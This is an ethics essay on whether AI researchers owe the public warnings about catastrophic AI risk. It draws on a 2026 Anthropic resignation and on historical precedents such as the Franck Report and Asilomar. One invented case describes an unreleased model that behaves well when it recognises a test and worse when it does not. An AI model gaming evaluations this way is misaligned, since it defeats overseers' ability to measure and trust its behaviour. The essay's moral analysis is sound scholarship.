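# Do AI researchers have a special duty to warn the public, and on what grounds?

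## What would a special duty to warn be?

A duty to warn is a moral requirement to tell people about a danger they face, though other considerations can outweigh it. Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say that it could cause a catastrophe, and some of them mean the death of everyone. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something about as bad. If people who hold such a view owe the public a warning that others do not, something about them must explain why. They know things that outsiders cannot find out, they helped make the systems, and some have grown rich doing it. The job itself may also carry the duty. Each of these is a possible *ground*, meaning a fact that gives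 someone a duty.

The question became very public on Tuesday 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. (Nolan gives the day as Monday, but *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) and most other reports give Tuesday, and 8 September was a Tuesday.) Anthropic is a *frontier AI company*, one of the handful that develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Coxon had previously worked at its chief rival, OpenAI. Over about three years at the two companies, he worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data.

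Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He thought people at OpenAI had never really taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but kept going because they believed no rival would be as careful. He added that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but admitted to fear in private. According to Huamani, the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

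Then two current Anthropic employees agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and estimated the chance at above 10 percent within a decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that he also believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Merchant's *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) reports that other current staff at Anthropic and OpenAI said much the same that week.

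Merchant thinks they are all mistaken about extinction. Marcus (2026) thinks so too in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but grants that Coxon was well placed to testify to what people inside the two companies think. How sure a person must be before raising an alarm is a separate question. The discussion below concerns what people owe if they sincerely believe in the danger and have some reason to.

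### Required, admirable or wrong?

Were Coxon, Hubinger and Marks obliged to do what they did, or was it good but optional? Philosophers call good but optional acts *supererogatory*. The standard example is running into a burning house to save a stranger.

Coxon's sacrifice doesn't show that his warning went beyond duty. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still held equity in OpenAI. Duty usually doesn't require large sacrifices, but this one came from resigning, not from warning the public. Hubinger and Marks told the public much the same thing and kept their jobs. Admiration for an act doesn't show that it went beyond duty either, since people admire a lifeguard who swims out through heavy surf even though the lifeguard has a duty to go.

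Some critics reject both answers. Gold's *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) reports that the software engineer Bryan Cantrill thinks technologists who spread this kind of fear act irresponsibly. Cantrill begins his own essay, *The contagion of fear* (The Observation Deck, 2026), by confessing to a prank he played as a first-year student. He and some friends walked into a packed computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, pulled out cables and ran from the room, and the pranksters could not stop the panic.

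The comparison is imperfect, because the students knew there was no virus, while Hubinger and Coxon meant what they wrote. But fear harms people and is hard to undo even when the warning is sincere, so any duty to warn has to be weighed against a duty not to frighten people without good reason. Gold adds that most people hear "10 percent" from someone with Hubinger's title as an expert estimate, when no field has a track record of predicting such an event. That is a good reason to be careful with numbers, but a weaker reason for silence, because a warning does not need a number. Coxon's statement that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, for example, did not include a percentage.

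*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* attributes the reticence of many people who worry about AI to cowardice. Cowardice is a fault of character, and a person can show it by failing to do something that nobody was entitled to demand. Showing that a researcher owed the public a warning therefore takes a further argument.

### Warning and the acts around it

Coxon did at least three things in one evening. He warned, resigned, and campaigned. An argument for one of these may not support the others.

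To warn, here, is to tell people about a danger without waiting for them to ask, so that they can act on it. The message need not be new. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) points out that Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 saying that safety had taken a back seat, that Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a similar message, and that neither drew anything like Coxon's audience. He thinks the difference is that this time colleagues who were still employees confirmed the story. If that is right, adding one's name to an existing warning can itself be a way of warning, and the excuse that the public has already heard the message is weaker than it looks. The excuse still has some force, because the hundredth researcher to say the same thing presumably adds less than the second.

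*Answering truthfully when asked* requires less than warning does. In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he mentioned the "chance that things go wrong". If that account is fair, the fault was evasiveness. Everyone has a duty not to mislead someone who asks a straight question, even about a subject they had no duty to raise. A researcher could also answer every question honestly for a whole career and never warn anybody, because nobody thought to ask about the danger.

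*Leaking* means passing on documents or facts that an employer keeps confidential. Coxon did not leak anything, and some journalists held that against him. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted screenshots, emails and particular incidents, and quotes the reporter Ian Krietzberg's judgement that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, since he revealed nothing about their practices that was not already public. Coxon may have had little to reveal. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that the race would force it to. Hubinger's reply was not a leak either, as The Next Web stressed in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Still, Forlini has a point about usefulness. If warnings without evidence mostly produce anxiety,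 a duty that a few vague sentences could satisfy would do the public little good, and the most important warnings would come from people who have seen something specific.

Many people resign without warning anyone, and a researcher can warn the public without resigning. One common objection to Coxon is that he might have done more good by staying and raising his concerns inside the company (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, 2026). That may be true, but it is an objection to leaving and doesn't count against staying and speaking publicly, as Hubinger and Marks did.

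*Campaigning* means pressing for a particular remedy. Coxon floated a temporary ban on making models more capable and urged other researchers to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies also campaigned that July, when they signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter calling for tools to slow AI development deliberately. Someone might have a duty to warn the public of a danger without knowing what to do about it. Forlini, whose main complaint is that Coxon never told readers what they were supposed to do, is therefore asking for more than a warning, though a warning is less useful if people can't act on it.

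### Rights, duties and verdicts

A *right* to warn means that others, especially employers, may not punish or gag a person for speaking. Current and former staff of frontier AI companies asked for this protection in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. A *duty* to warn requires the person to speak. Most rights come with no duty to use them. For example, a citizen with the right to stand for parliament does nothing wrong by choosing not to. The situation is more awkward when a person has a moral duty to speak but a contract or an employer stands in the way. The lack of protection doesn't cancel the duty, but it means the person has to sacrifice more to fulfil it, and that sacrifice may matter a great deal.

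A duty can be *general*, which everyone has towards everyone, or *special*, which only some people have because of what they did, know, promised, gained or are. Anyone who walks past a block of flats and smells gas has a general duty to ring the bells, since it takes a minute and may save lives. If the fitter who left the valve open walks past, that person has a special duty as well. Other passers-by may go home once a neighbour has started ringing bells, but the fitter should stay. The fitter also has to put up with more trouble and embarrassment before anyone would accept an excuse.

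A general duty can fall on very few people, and this causes much confusion in arguments about AI. If only one person in the street can smell gas, only that person can raise the alarm, but anyone else who smelled it would have the same duty. Some of what people call the special responsibility of AI researchers may likewise be a general duty that researchers have an unusual opportunity to carry out.

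Finally, the duties at issue are *pro tanto*, meaning that they count in their own right but can be outweighed by other duties or by the sacrifice they require. A doctor who has promised to be home for dinner is right to break the promise to stop at a car crash, but the promise still counts, so the doctor should ring home to explain. Similarly, a researcher might have a real duty to warn and still be right, all things considered, to keep quiet this month, because speaking would give away something dangerous or would be ruinous. The duty would still count, so the researcher might have to speak later or find another way to get the information to someone who can use it. A ground for the duty therefore gives a researcher a reason of a certain weight to warn, but whether a particular researcher should warn also depends on the other considerations in the case.

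### Four tests for a ground

Each proposed ground has to face the same four questions.

1. Does it single out AI researchers?
2. Does it call for warning, rather than for some other act?
3. Does it survive its best objection?
4. How much cost does it require a person to bear?

Many attractive arguments fail on the first question. One is that researchers must warn because they can easily reach the public. Forlini notes that after Coxon's posts, the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Crow can reach far more people than almost any engineer at Anthropic with no more effort, so if reach were the ground for the duty, hers would be stronger than the engineer's.

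Some arguments fail to answer the second question because they prove only a duty to do *something*. So8res argues that anyone who takes on the building of superintelligence also takes on a responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make building it necessary. Even if that is right, warning the public is only one way to change those circumstances, alongside lobbying governments, negotiating with rivals and refusing to build, so a person might meet the responsibility without ever addressing the public. Likewise, someone who profits from a danger may owe the money back, which is different from owing information. A ground for a duty to warn has to explain why researchers owe information, and why they owe it to the public.

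Objections usually weaken a ground for the duty rather than defeat it, so it is useful to know what remains of it. Coxon mentions the most common objection in his thread when he asks fellow researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". This is *replaceability*, the claim that someone else would have done the same work, so doing it made little difference. Replaceability may weaken a duty based on having caused the danger, but it does not obviously weaken one based on knowing about the danger.

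What a person would lose by speaking has to be compared with how much sacrifice a given ground for the duty can require. The *duty of easy rescue* is the general duty to prevent serious harm to others when one can do so with little sacrifice, so it no longer applies once the sacrifice is more than small. Other grounds, such as having caused the harm, seem to require more. A driver who has knocked down a cyclist may not drive on to catch a flight, even an expensive one. The comparison is harder when speaking could also harm other people. The Information, in *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, suggested that the controversy over Hubinger's reply might complicate Anthropic's coming share offering, in which colleagues who had no say in the post had a financial stake.

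### Four invented people

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks differ in too many ways to make good test cases. Four invented people make it easier to see which fact would create a special duty to warn. All four believe, after some thought, that AI has about a one in ten chance of killing most of humanity within a decade, and none has yet said so in public.

The *training engineer* is one of several hundred people who work on pretraining at a frontier AI company. His work makes each new model slightly better. He has unvested shares worth more than his house, a confidentiality agreement, and no say in what the company builds or releases. Any attentive reader of published research could piece together most of what he knows about the danger.

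The *evaluator* works at the same company, testing models before release. She has seen results the company has not published, showing that an unreleased model behaved well whenever it recognised a test and noticeably worse when it did not. She has never trained a model, and she took the job to make the systems safer. Like the engineer, she is an *ordinary researcher*, meaning a researcher or engineer without authority over what the company builds, releases or discloses.

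The *professor* has never worked for an AI company. Fifteen years ago she published a training method out of curiosity, without thinking about danger, and every large system now uses some version of it. She has tenure, and journalists return her calls, but she has no shares and no access to unreleased models.

The *chief executive* founded the company where the engineer and the evaluator work. He is a *senior leader*, which here means someone with authority over what a company builds and what it tells the public. He owns a large part of the company and can get a television interview the same day. He also has investors and a board, as well as rivals who would be glad to see him fail.

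If the duty comes from privileged knowledge (facts about AI systems or companies that insiders have and the public cannot get), the evaluator has it and the professor does not. If it comes from having helped create the danger, the professor does have it, and the evaluator has a fair case for being exempt. If it comes from profit, it applies to the engineer and the chief executive, who profit in very different amounts, but not to the professor. The chief executive seems to have the duty on every ground, and he is also the only one of the four who could reduce the danger directly instead of telling people about it.

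## What reasons did earlier scientists give for warning the public?

Earlier scientists also had to decide whether to speak up about dangers in their own fields, and some wrote down their reasons. Three of the cases below are warnings about atomic bombs in 1945, gene splicing in 1974 and climate change in 2019. The fourth is the trial of a group of Italian earthquake experts, where prosecutors rather than scientists said what the experts had owed the public.

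### The Franck Report, 1945

In June 1945 the United States was weeks away from testing an atomic bomb, which hardly anyone knew about outside the Manhattan Project, the secret programme building it. On 1 June a government body called the Interim Committee concluded that the country should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist Arthur Compton told staff at the project's Chicago laboratory the next day, as Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* recounts. By 11 June seven of them, chaired by the physicist James Franck, had finished a reply. They advised against a surprise attack because they expected it to start an arms race and make international control less likely, and they suggested first showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren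 island.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) appealed to privileged knowledge in *The Franck Report*. Although they claimed no authority on national policy, they had found themselves among a few citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", and therefore felt a duty to urge the government to take it seriously. They also thought that their familiarity with the science obliged them to suggest solutions, and that they could no longer disclaim responsibility for what others did with their discoveries, as scientists had in the past.

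Franck and his colleagues said they could no longer disclaim responsibility because nuclear power was far more dangerous than any earlier invention. Having helped build it did not by itself set them apart from earlier inventors, such as those of the aeroplane. Their argument therefore depends on how big the danger is, as well as on their having helped create it. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone can use the same argument, but someone who expects AI to bring mostly fraud and unemployment would need a different one.

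The Chicago scientists' privileged knowledge was also narrower than it might seem. They insisted that physicists abroad already knew the basic facts of nuclear power. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, recalls in The Nation's *Hiroshima Day* that his ninth-grade teacher in Michigan had come across a wartime magazine article about a possible uranium bomb, and in the autumn of 1944 asked the class to write about what such a weapon would mean for humanity. As Ellsberg remembers it, all the pupils decided that humanity could not handle it. Unlike the 13-year-olds in that class, the Chicago scientists knew that the bomb nearly existed and that the government meant to drop it on Japan without warning. In this respect they resemble the evaluator, who has unpublished test results, more than the training engineer.

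James Franck and his colleagues took their warning about the atomic bomb to people who could still change the decision, as Roger Boisjoly did when he argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The public could not read the Franck Report. The surviving original, number two of six copies, is stamped SECRET and carries a notice that the Espionage Act forbids showing it to anyone unauthorised. Yet Franck and his colleagues thought that public opinion mattered. They cited polls in which Americans opposed using poison gas on Japan, and doubted that the same Americans, if they understood atomic explosions, would support their country being the first to use the bomb.

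Knowing about a danger that others don't is a good reason to tell someone who can act, but telling the public requires a further reason. One such reason is that officials have heard the warning and done nothing. That was soon true here, since the government rejected the advice and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Ellsberg adds that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, deliberately held back a separate petition by the scientists, so it never reached President Truman.

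Another argument is that the public was entitled to a say. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the report, made it in a letter to the *New York Times* in June 1971, which Ellsberg quotes. Before Hiroshima, Rabinowitch had spent sleepless nights wondering whether to reveal, perhaps through a newspaper, what the government was about to do "without consultation with its people". Twenty-five years later he felt he would have been right to do it, which is a little weaker than saying he had been obliged to. He would have risked prison and would have told Japan about the bomb in the middle of a war, so even a strong duty might have been outweighed.

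The public did not see the report until May 1946, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch had helped to found, printed a censored version. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, quotes an officer who believed that the scientists wanted it declassified to show that they had seen the problems before the bombs fell. By then the report was evidence of a past warning, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (2020) calls it the seminal document on nuclear arms control. The campaign that grew up around it came from a conviction that scientists had "a right, if not a duty, to speak out", in the words of the University at Albany guide to Rabinowitch's papers. Many of those who joined the campaign had never worked on the bomb.

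### The letter on recombinant DNA, 1974

Molecular biologists went public much earlier. Recombinant DNA is DNA that a researcher makes by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the tumour virus's genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted others, then postponed the experiment because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

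In June 1973, researchers at a conference in New Hampshire heard that a new enzyme made it easy to produce recombinant DNA molecules. Two of them asked the chairs that afternoon for a discussion of the hazards. One of the chairs, Maxine Singer, opened it the next morning, and the U.S. House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) reprints her remarks. She said they had a responsibility for the safety of laboratory staff and the public "because we are doing these experiments, and because we recognize the potential difficulties". Her reasons were that they were helping to create the danger and that they knew about it. Neither reason alone requires a public warning, because researchers can also protect people by working more carefully or by stopping. But after about half an hour, the group voted to write to the National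 Academy of Sciences and agreed to publish the letter.

The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* in July 1974, the committee's eleven members asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked for a government advisory committee and an international meeting.

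The signatories wrote of their "concern" rather than a duty, and admitted that this concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They cited unpublished results by three of their group, but they relied little on secrets. The people who raised the alarm in New Hampshire had needed only a conference talk and their training. *Expertise*, the ability to see what a fact means, doesn't require access to anything confidential, and the professor has plenty of it.

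The letter was for other scientists, because only they could hold off on the experiments. But its signatories also published it openly and released it at a press conference, so the public learned of the hazard at about the same time as most biologists. The signatories were also giving up some of their own experiments, which matters when AI researchers cite the letter as a precedent.

Scientists everywhere observed the halt. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California, with 16 journalists present, and agreed to resume the experiments under strict rules. Fredrickson calls what followed half a decade of recriminations and anxiety, with town meetings, draft laws and attempts to get courts to ban the research. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that researchers had since done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm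 to public health.

In March 1977, at the height of the trouble, the television journalist Jim Lehrer asked Berg whether the warning had been a mistake. Berg replied that speaking out had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it over again, according to Distillations. He seems correct that it was right at the time, because people have to decide whether to warn on the evidence they have, and in 1974 nobody could rule the danger out. But the public was afraid of a hazard that apparently did not exist, which gives some support to Cantrill's complaint about technologists who spread alarm.

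Singer addressed the objection more directly that month. She conceded that her colleagues had been right to predict an irrational public reaction, but said other considerations outweighed it. One was that scientists have a responsibility to the public, which supports their work in the hope of benefiting from it. This reason applies better to university researchers on government grants than to employees of frontier AI companies, whose salaries come from investors and customers. Looking back in 1995, Berg and Singer added that being forthright hadaided the field, because Congress never passed restrictive laws and officials relaxed the rules as evidence came in. That gives a field a reason to want its members to speak up early, but it doesn't show that any of them had a duty to the public to do so.

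### The climate warning, 2019

*World Scientists’ Warning of a Climate Emergency*, by Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, gives the boldest statement of a duty to warn and the least argument for it. The article begins, "Scientists have a moral obligation to clearly warn humanity of any catastrophic threat". On the basis of that obligation and a set of graphs, Ripple, Wolf and colleagues declared a climate emergency, along with 11,258 signatories from 153 countries. The article never explains where the obligation comes from, perhaps because they thought it too obvious to need defending.

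The duty to warn is less obvious once we look for the argument that Ripple and colleagues left out. It can't rest on privileged knowledge, because they deliberately chose indicators that anyone can look up, such as emissions, meat production, tree cover and the extent of sea ice. It can't rest on having caused the danger either, because they hold the most affluent countries mainly responsible for past emissions, and a climate scientist in such a country is no more to blame than a dentist there. They also didn't claim that scientists had profited from the danger.

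Expertise is a better ground for the duty. Anyone can download a graph of ocean acidity, but most people need help to see why it matters. Expertise, though, would give a duty only to people who understand the particular threat, and Ripple and colleagues wrote about scientists in general and *any* catastrophic threat. Taken literally, their claim would require a botanist to warn the world about AI. One could defend the broad version by saying that science is a profession whose members have promised, in effect, to look out for the public. Or one could say that signing a warning is easy and might help, but then people outside science would have the same duty.

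The 2019 article by Ripple and colleagues contained little news. They note that scientists from 50 nations had agreed on the need for urgent action at a conference in Geneva exactly forty years earlier, and that many similar alarms had followed. If there was still a duty to warn in 2019, it must be able to continue after the public has heard the message, perhaps for as long as the public fails to act on it. That would make the duty much more demanding, and it would make warning harder to distinguish from campaigning. Ripple and colleagues openly went beyond warning, proposing to leave fossil fuels in the ground, eat mostly plants, and stabilise the world's population.

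The clearest direct result was more signatures. Ripple and colleagues later listed 15,831 from 167 countries on the project's website. Numbers like these make a warning more credible, but they can't supply the missing grounds for the obligation, since thousands of people can agree that they have one while holding quite different reasons for it.

### L'Aquila, 2009

For months in early 2009, small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. The government's Major Risks Commission, a panel of experts, met there to assess the threat. Days later, early on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck. It killed 309 people, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*.

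Prosecutors charged six scientists and one official with manslaughter. According to Eos, they alleged that the seven had assessed the risk inadequately and falsely reassured the population, and had thereby contributed to 29 of the deaths. The Local reports that the prosecution relied heavily on a statement by the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, that the tremors posed "no danger". Prosecutors argued that such reassurances had persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake. Many scientists abroad thought the men were on trial for failing to predict the earthquake, and AFP's *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014) begins by describing the case that way. A conviction on those grounds would have been absurd, because nobody can predict the day of an earthquake.

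In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years. On 10 November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. People waiting outside shouted "shame", according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. A year later Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals and the reduced sentence, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

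The prosecutors said the experts should have made the real risk clear, but that duty to warn came from what the men had been appointed to do and what residents had heard from them. Suppose a seismologist in Milan had read about the tremors, felt uneasy and told no one. People in L'Aquila would still have had their own fears, and some would have gone outside. Someone who tells them there is no danger can persuade them to stay inside, and they have good reason to listen to a government expert. A false reassurance can therefore leave people worse off than silence, and whoever gave it has a special duty to correct it.

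If Coxon is right that AI executives sound calmer in the press than in private, L'Aquila is a worrying precedent for a chief executive who gives reassuring interviews. It applies much less to an engineer who trains models and has never told the public anything.

Reassurance can also mislead when it is true. The writer David Wolman investigated the first trial and thought the scientists were unjustly convicted. AFP quotes him as observing that a scientist who hears "improbable" remembers that rare events happen, while other people take it to mean "it ain't gonna happen". An AI researcher who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten could truthfully call it unlikely on television, and many viewers would conclude that they had nothing to worry about.

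The verdicts are only limited evidence about whether scientists have a moral duty to warn the public. The only person whose conviction survived was the man who had said "no danger", which is suggestive. But the courts were deciding who was criminally guilty of causing deaths, and people can fail in a moral duty without committing manslaughter.

### Why the cases can't settle the question

These cases include precedents for almost every ground for warning the public except profit, which none of these scientists gave as a reason. The AI case is unusual in this respect because many of the people who say they fear the technology own shares in the companies building it.

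The precedents don't show whether a duty to warn comes from helping to build something or from knowing what it could do, because the two grounds appear together. They often do, since people often learn what something can do by building it. Franck's group had helped to make the bomb and also knew about the plan to use it, and Singer gave both kinds of reason in one sentence. We can't tell from the documents whether a cleaner at the Chicago laboratory who found the report in a wastepaper basket would have owed anyone a warning, or whether Franck would have if he had done the physics and left before anyone mentioned Japan.

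Climate scientists are the closest thing to a test case, because they had no secrets and no special part in causing the danger, yet still felt obliged to warn the public. Many of the physicists who joined the campaign after the war without having worked on the bomb apparently felt the same way. But people can feel obliged when they have no duty, and even if these scientists did have one, it may not have belonged especially to scientists. The record is also lopsided, because scientists who decide against speaking rarely publish their reasons, and Rabinowitch took a quarter of a century to publish his. Invented people such as the evaluator and the professor are more useful here, because each can have one ground for a duty without the others.

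## Must anyone who can warn at small cost do so?

If climate scientists had a duty to warn the public in 2019, the simplest explanation is that warning was easy and might save lives. AI researchers could have a duty to warn for the same reason. This would be a duty of easy rescue, which doesn't depend on who built the systems, who has seen secret test results or who got rich.

### The child in the pond

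Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He argued that he should wade in and save the child, even though his clothes would get muddy. He was writing in November 1971, when war, a cyclone and poverty had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees, and he wanted to show that well-off people had to help them too.

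Singer stated his principle in two versions. The strong version requires people to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything "of comparable moral importance". The weak version covers only *very* bad things and doesn't require people to sacrifice anything morally significant. A career matters morally, though less than a life, so the strong version would require someone to give up a career to save a stranger's life, while the weak version presumably would not. Singer thought his argument needed only the weak version. An evening spent writing a public statement is about as trivial a sacrifice as the muddy clothes in his drowning-child example, so both versions require the statement if it would prevent deaths.

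The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued for a similar duty on different grounds in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. He held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. One of these is his *Rescue Principle*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*. Under this principle, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone when a slight or even moderate sacrifice would be enough. This requires more than Singer's weak version, since a moderate sacrifice can mean giving up something that matters, but much less than his strong one.

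Scanlon's *Principle of Helpfulness* is less famous but matters more here, because his example is about information. Suppose you know something that would save another person a great deal of time and effort in pursuing her life's project, though she isn't desperate for it. Scanlon thought it would be wrong to keep it from her simply out of indifference, without a compelling reason.

If people owe each other that kind of tip, they presumably owe at least as much when the information concerns a threat to someone's life. The principle also covers warnings that don't reduce the danger. A student choosing between a six-year degree and a two-year one might want to know that people who build AI doubt the world will last the decade, even if she can't do anything about it.

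Liao (2002), in a review of *What We Owe to Each Other*, objects that help of this kind goes beyond duty. He imagines a man so rich that he could, at very little cost to himself, buy a yacht for a stranger who dreams of sailing around the world. Buying it would be generous, but Liao doesn't think the man has to. He believes we owe people what everyone needs for a good life, such as food, water and education, but not whatever their particular dreams require. That seems right about the yacht, but knowing about a serious threat to your life is much more like having clean water, so Liao's objection doesn't undermine most of the case for warning.

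Scanlon's own wording sets a more awkward limit, since he condemns people who withhold information out of indifference. A researcher who stays silent because he isn't sure of his facts or fears causing a panic is not indifferent, and he may have the compelling reason that Scanlon allows for.

### Is a warning really cheap?

A person who can't swim can still help someone who is drowning by telling people who can, and leaving the hard part to them. Warning one person also takes nothing away from another, whereas money sent to one refugee can't also feed a second. A warning that reaches ten million people takes no more effort to write than one that reaches ten.

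Many legal systems treat raising the alarm as a bystander's minimum duty. The common law, which most English-speaking countries inherited, generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, even one who is drowning. It does impose special duties on people who created the hazard and on those in a special relationship with the victim, such as parents and bus drivers. By 2009, however, ten American states had laws requiring people in certain emergencies at least to call the police or get help, though prosecutors rarely used these laws.

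Much of continental Europe and Latin America goes further and legally requires people to help others in danger. In 2016 a man collapsed in the lobby of a bank in Essen, Germany, and several customers stepped over him. He later died. Customers who had done nothing had to pay fines of several thousand euros, but one who had phoned the emergency services faced no charge. Israeli law also counts notifying the authorities as giving assistance. Danish law requires people to alert the authorities, or do something similar, to prevent an impending disaster that could cost lives, unless this would involve particular danger or sacrifice. Sweden has no general law requiring ordinary citizens to rescue anyone, but it does require them to warn others if they discover a hazard such as a fire, explosives or poison.

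The Swedish rule suggests that a society can consider rescue too much to ask of strangers and still expect them to give a warning. It doesn't settle much about AI, though, because legislators had burning buildings in mind, where the danger is obvious and the fire brigade knows what to do. Experts disagree about whether AI will kill people on a large scale, and there is no agreed way to prevent it.

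A warning can also burden people other than the one who gives it. Stephanie Collins, in *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?*, argues that three kinds of cost decide whether help is easy enough to be a duty: costs to the helper, to the people helped, and to ideals. A frightening post might take ten minutes to write and keep a million readers awake for a night. If it overstated the evidence, it would also damage the ideal that scientists tell the public no more than they know. Bryan Cantrill's complaint about contagious fear is therefore relevant to whether the warning is an easy rescue at all, and a researcher can't answer it by pointing out how little effort the warning took.

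### Four hundred lives

A warning about AI needs more to go right than a shout for help at a pond, which mainly needs someone to hear it. People have to believe the warning, governments have to act on it, and their action has to work, so any one warning will probably change nothing. But with so many lives at stake, even a tiny chance of changing something may still matter a lot.

Take the 5 percent chance that the typical researcher gave in the 2022 survey, and suppose that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Suppose also that one more warning cuts the chance by a millionth part of itself, from 5 percent to 4.999995 percent. Multiplying the three numbers gives:

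5% × 8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 400

The warning saves 400 lives *in expectation*, which is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the chance of saving them. It has about a 1 in 20 million chance of preventing the catastrophe, and otherwise it saves nobody.

If 400 expected lives count the same as 400 children in ponds, the training engineer has to do far more than spend an evening writing. He would have to give up his shares, which are worth more than his house, and even his freedom if warning the public required it, because neither is worth 400 lives. On Singer's strong version, he would have to speak even if it got him killed. He would also have to give a second warning if it had only a tenth of the effect, because it would still save 40 people in expectation. Singer accepts this kind of conclusion about famine. He thinks his argument implies that people ought to work full time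 to relieve suffering, except where exhaustion would make them less effective.

The calculation also depends on how much one warning reduces the risk, which nobody can measure. If a warning cuts the risk by a billionth of its size rather than a millionth, it saves less than half a life on average. It might even make things worse, for instance by persuading a government that the technology is so powerful that it must build it before its rivals do. Depending on a guess, the engineer could be required to ruin himself or to do nothing, so the calculation is a poor way to decide how much he owes. It does help rebut the excuse that a single voice is too small to matter, because a very small influence over a very large danger can justify spending an evening on a warning.

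### Why defenders of easy rescue cap the cost

Most people who believe in a duty of easy rescue limit how much a rescuer must give up, rather than letting the number of lives at stake settle it. The usual reason is that people have their own lives to lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of this reason in Scanlon's terms. Someone could reasonably reject a principle that took all her time and energy, because it would leave no room for her own projects and so fail to respect her as a person. But a starving person can make the same complaint about a principle that lets others leave her to starve.

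Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, concludes that in the world as it is, Scanlon's theory requires people to help the needy about as much as utilitarianism does. Utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, is notoriously demanding. She also defends a stricter principle than Scanlon's, under which people must make even great sacrifices, such as giving most of their income to aid agencies, to prevent something very bad from happening to someone.

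So the limit is open to dispute. But if Ashford's principle requires researchers to wreck their careers, it also requires much else, including of people who don't work in AI. A warning that takes an evening is a duty with or without the limit, if it has a reasonable chance of doing some good.

In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), the philosopher Theron Pummer explains how the duty to rescue can have a limit even when the lives at stake have enormous value. He separates reasons that *require* an act from reasons that merely *permit* someone not to do it. The strangers' lives give the rescuer a requiring reason, while what the rescuer would lose gives a permitting reason, which can make it permissible to refuse without making it wrong to go ahead. So we can admire someone who loses an arm saving a stranger and not blame someone who wouldn't.

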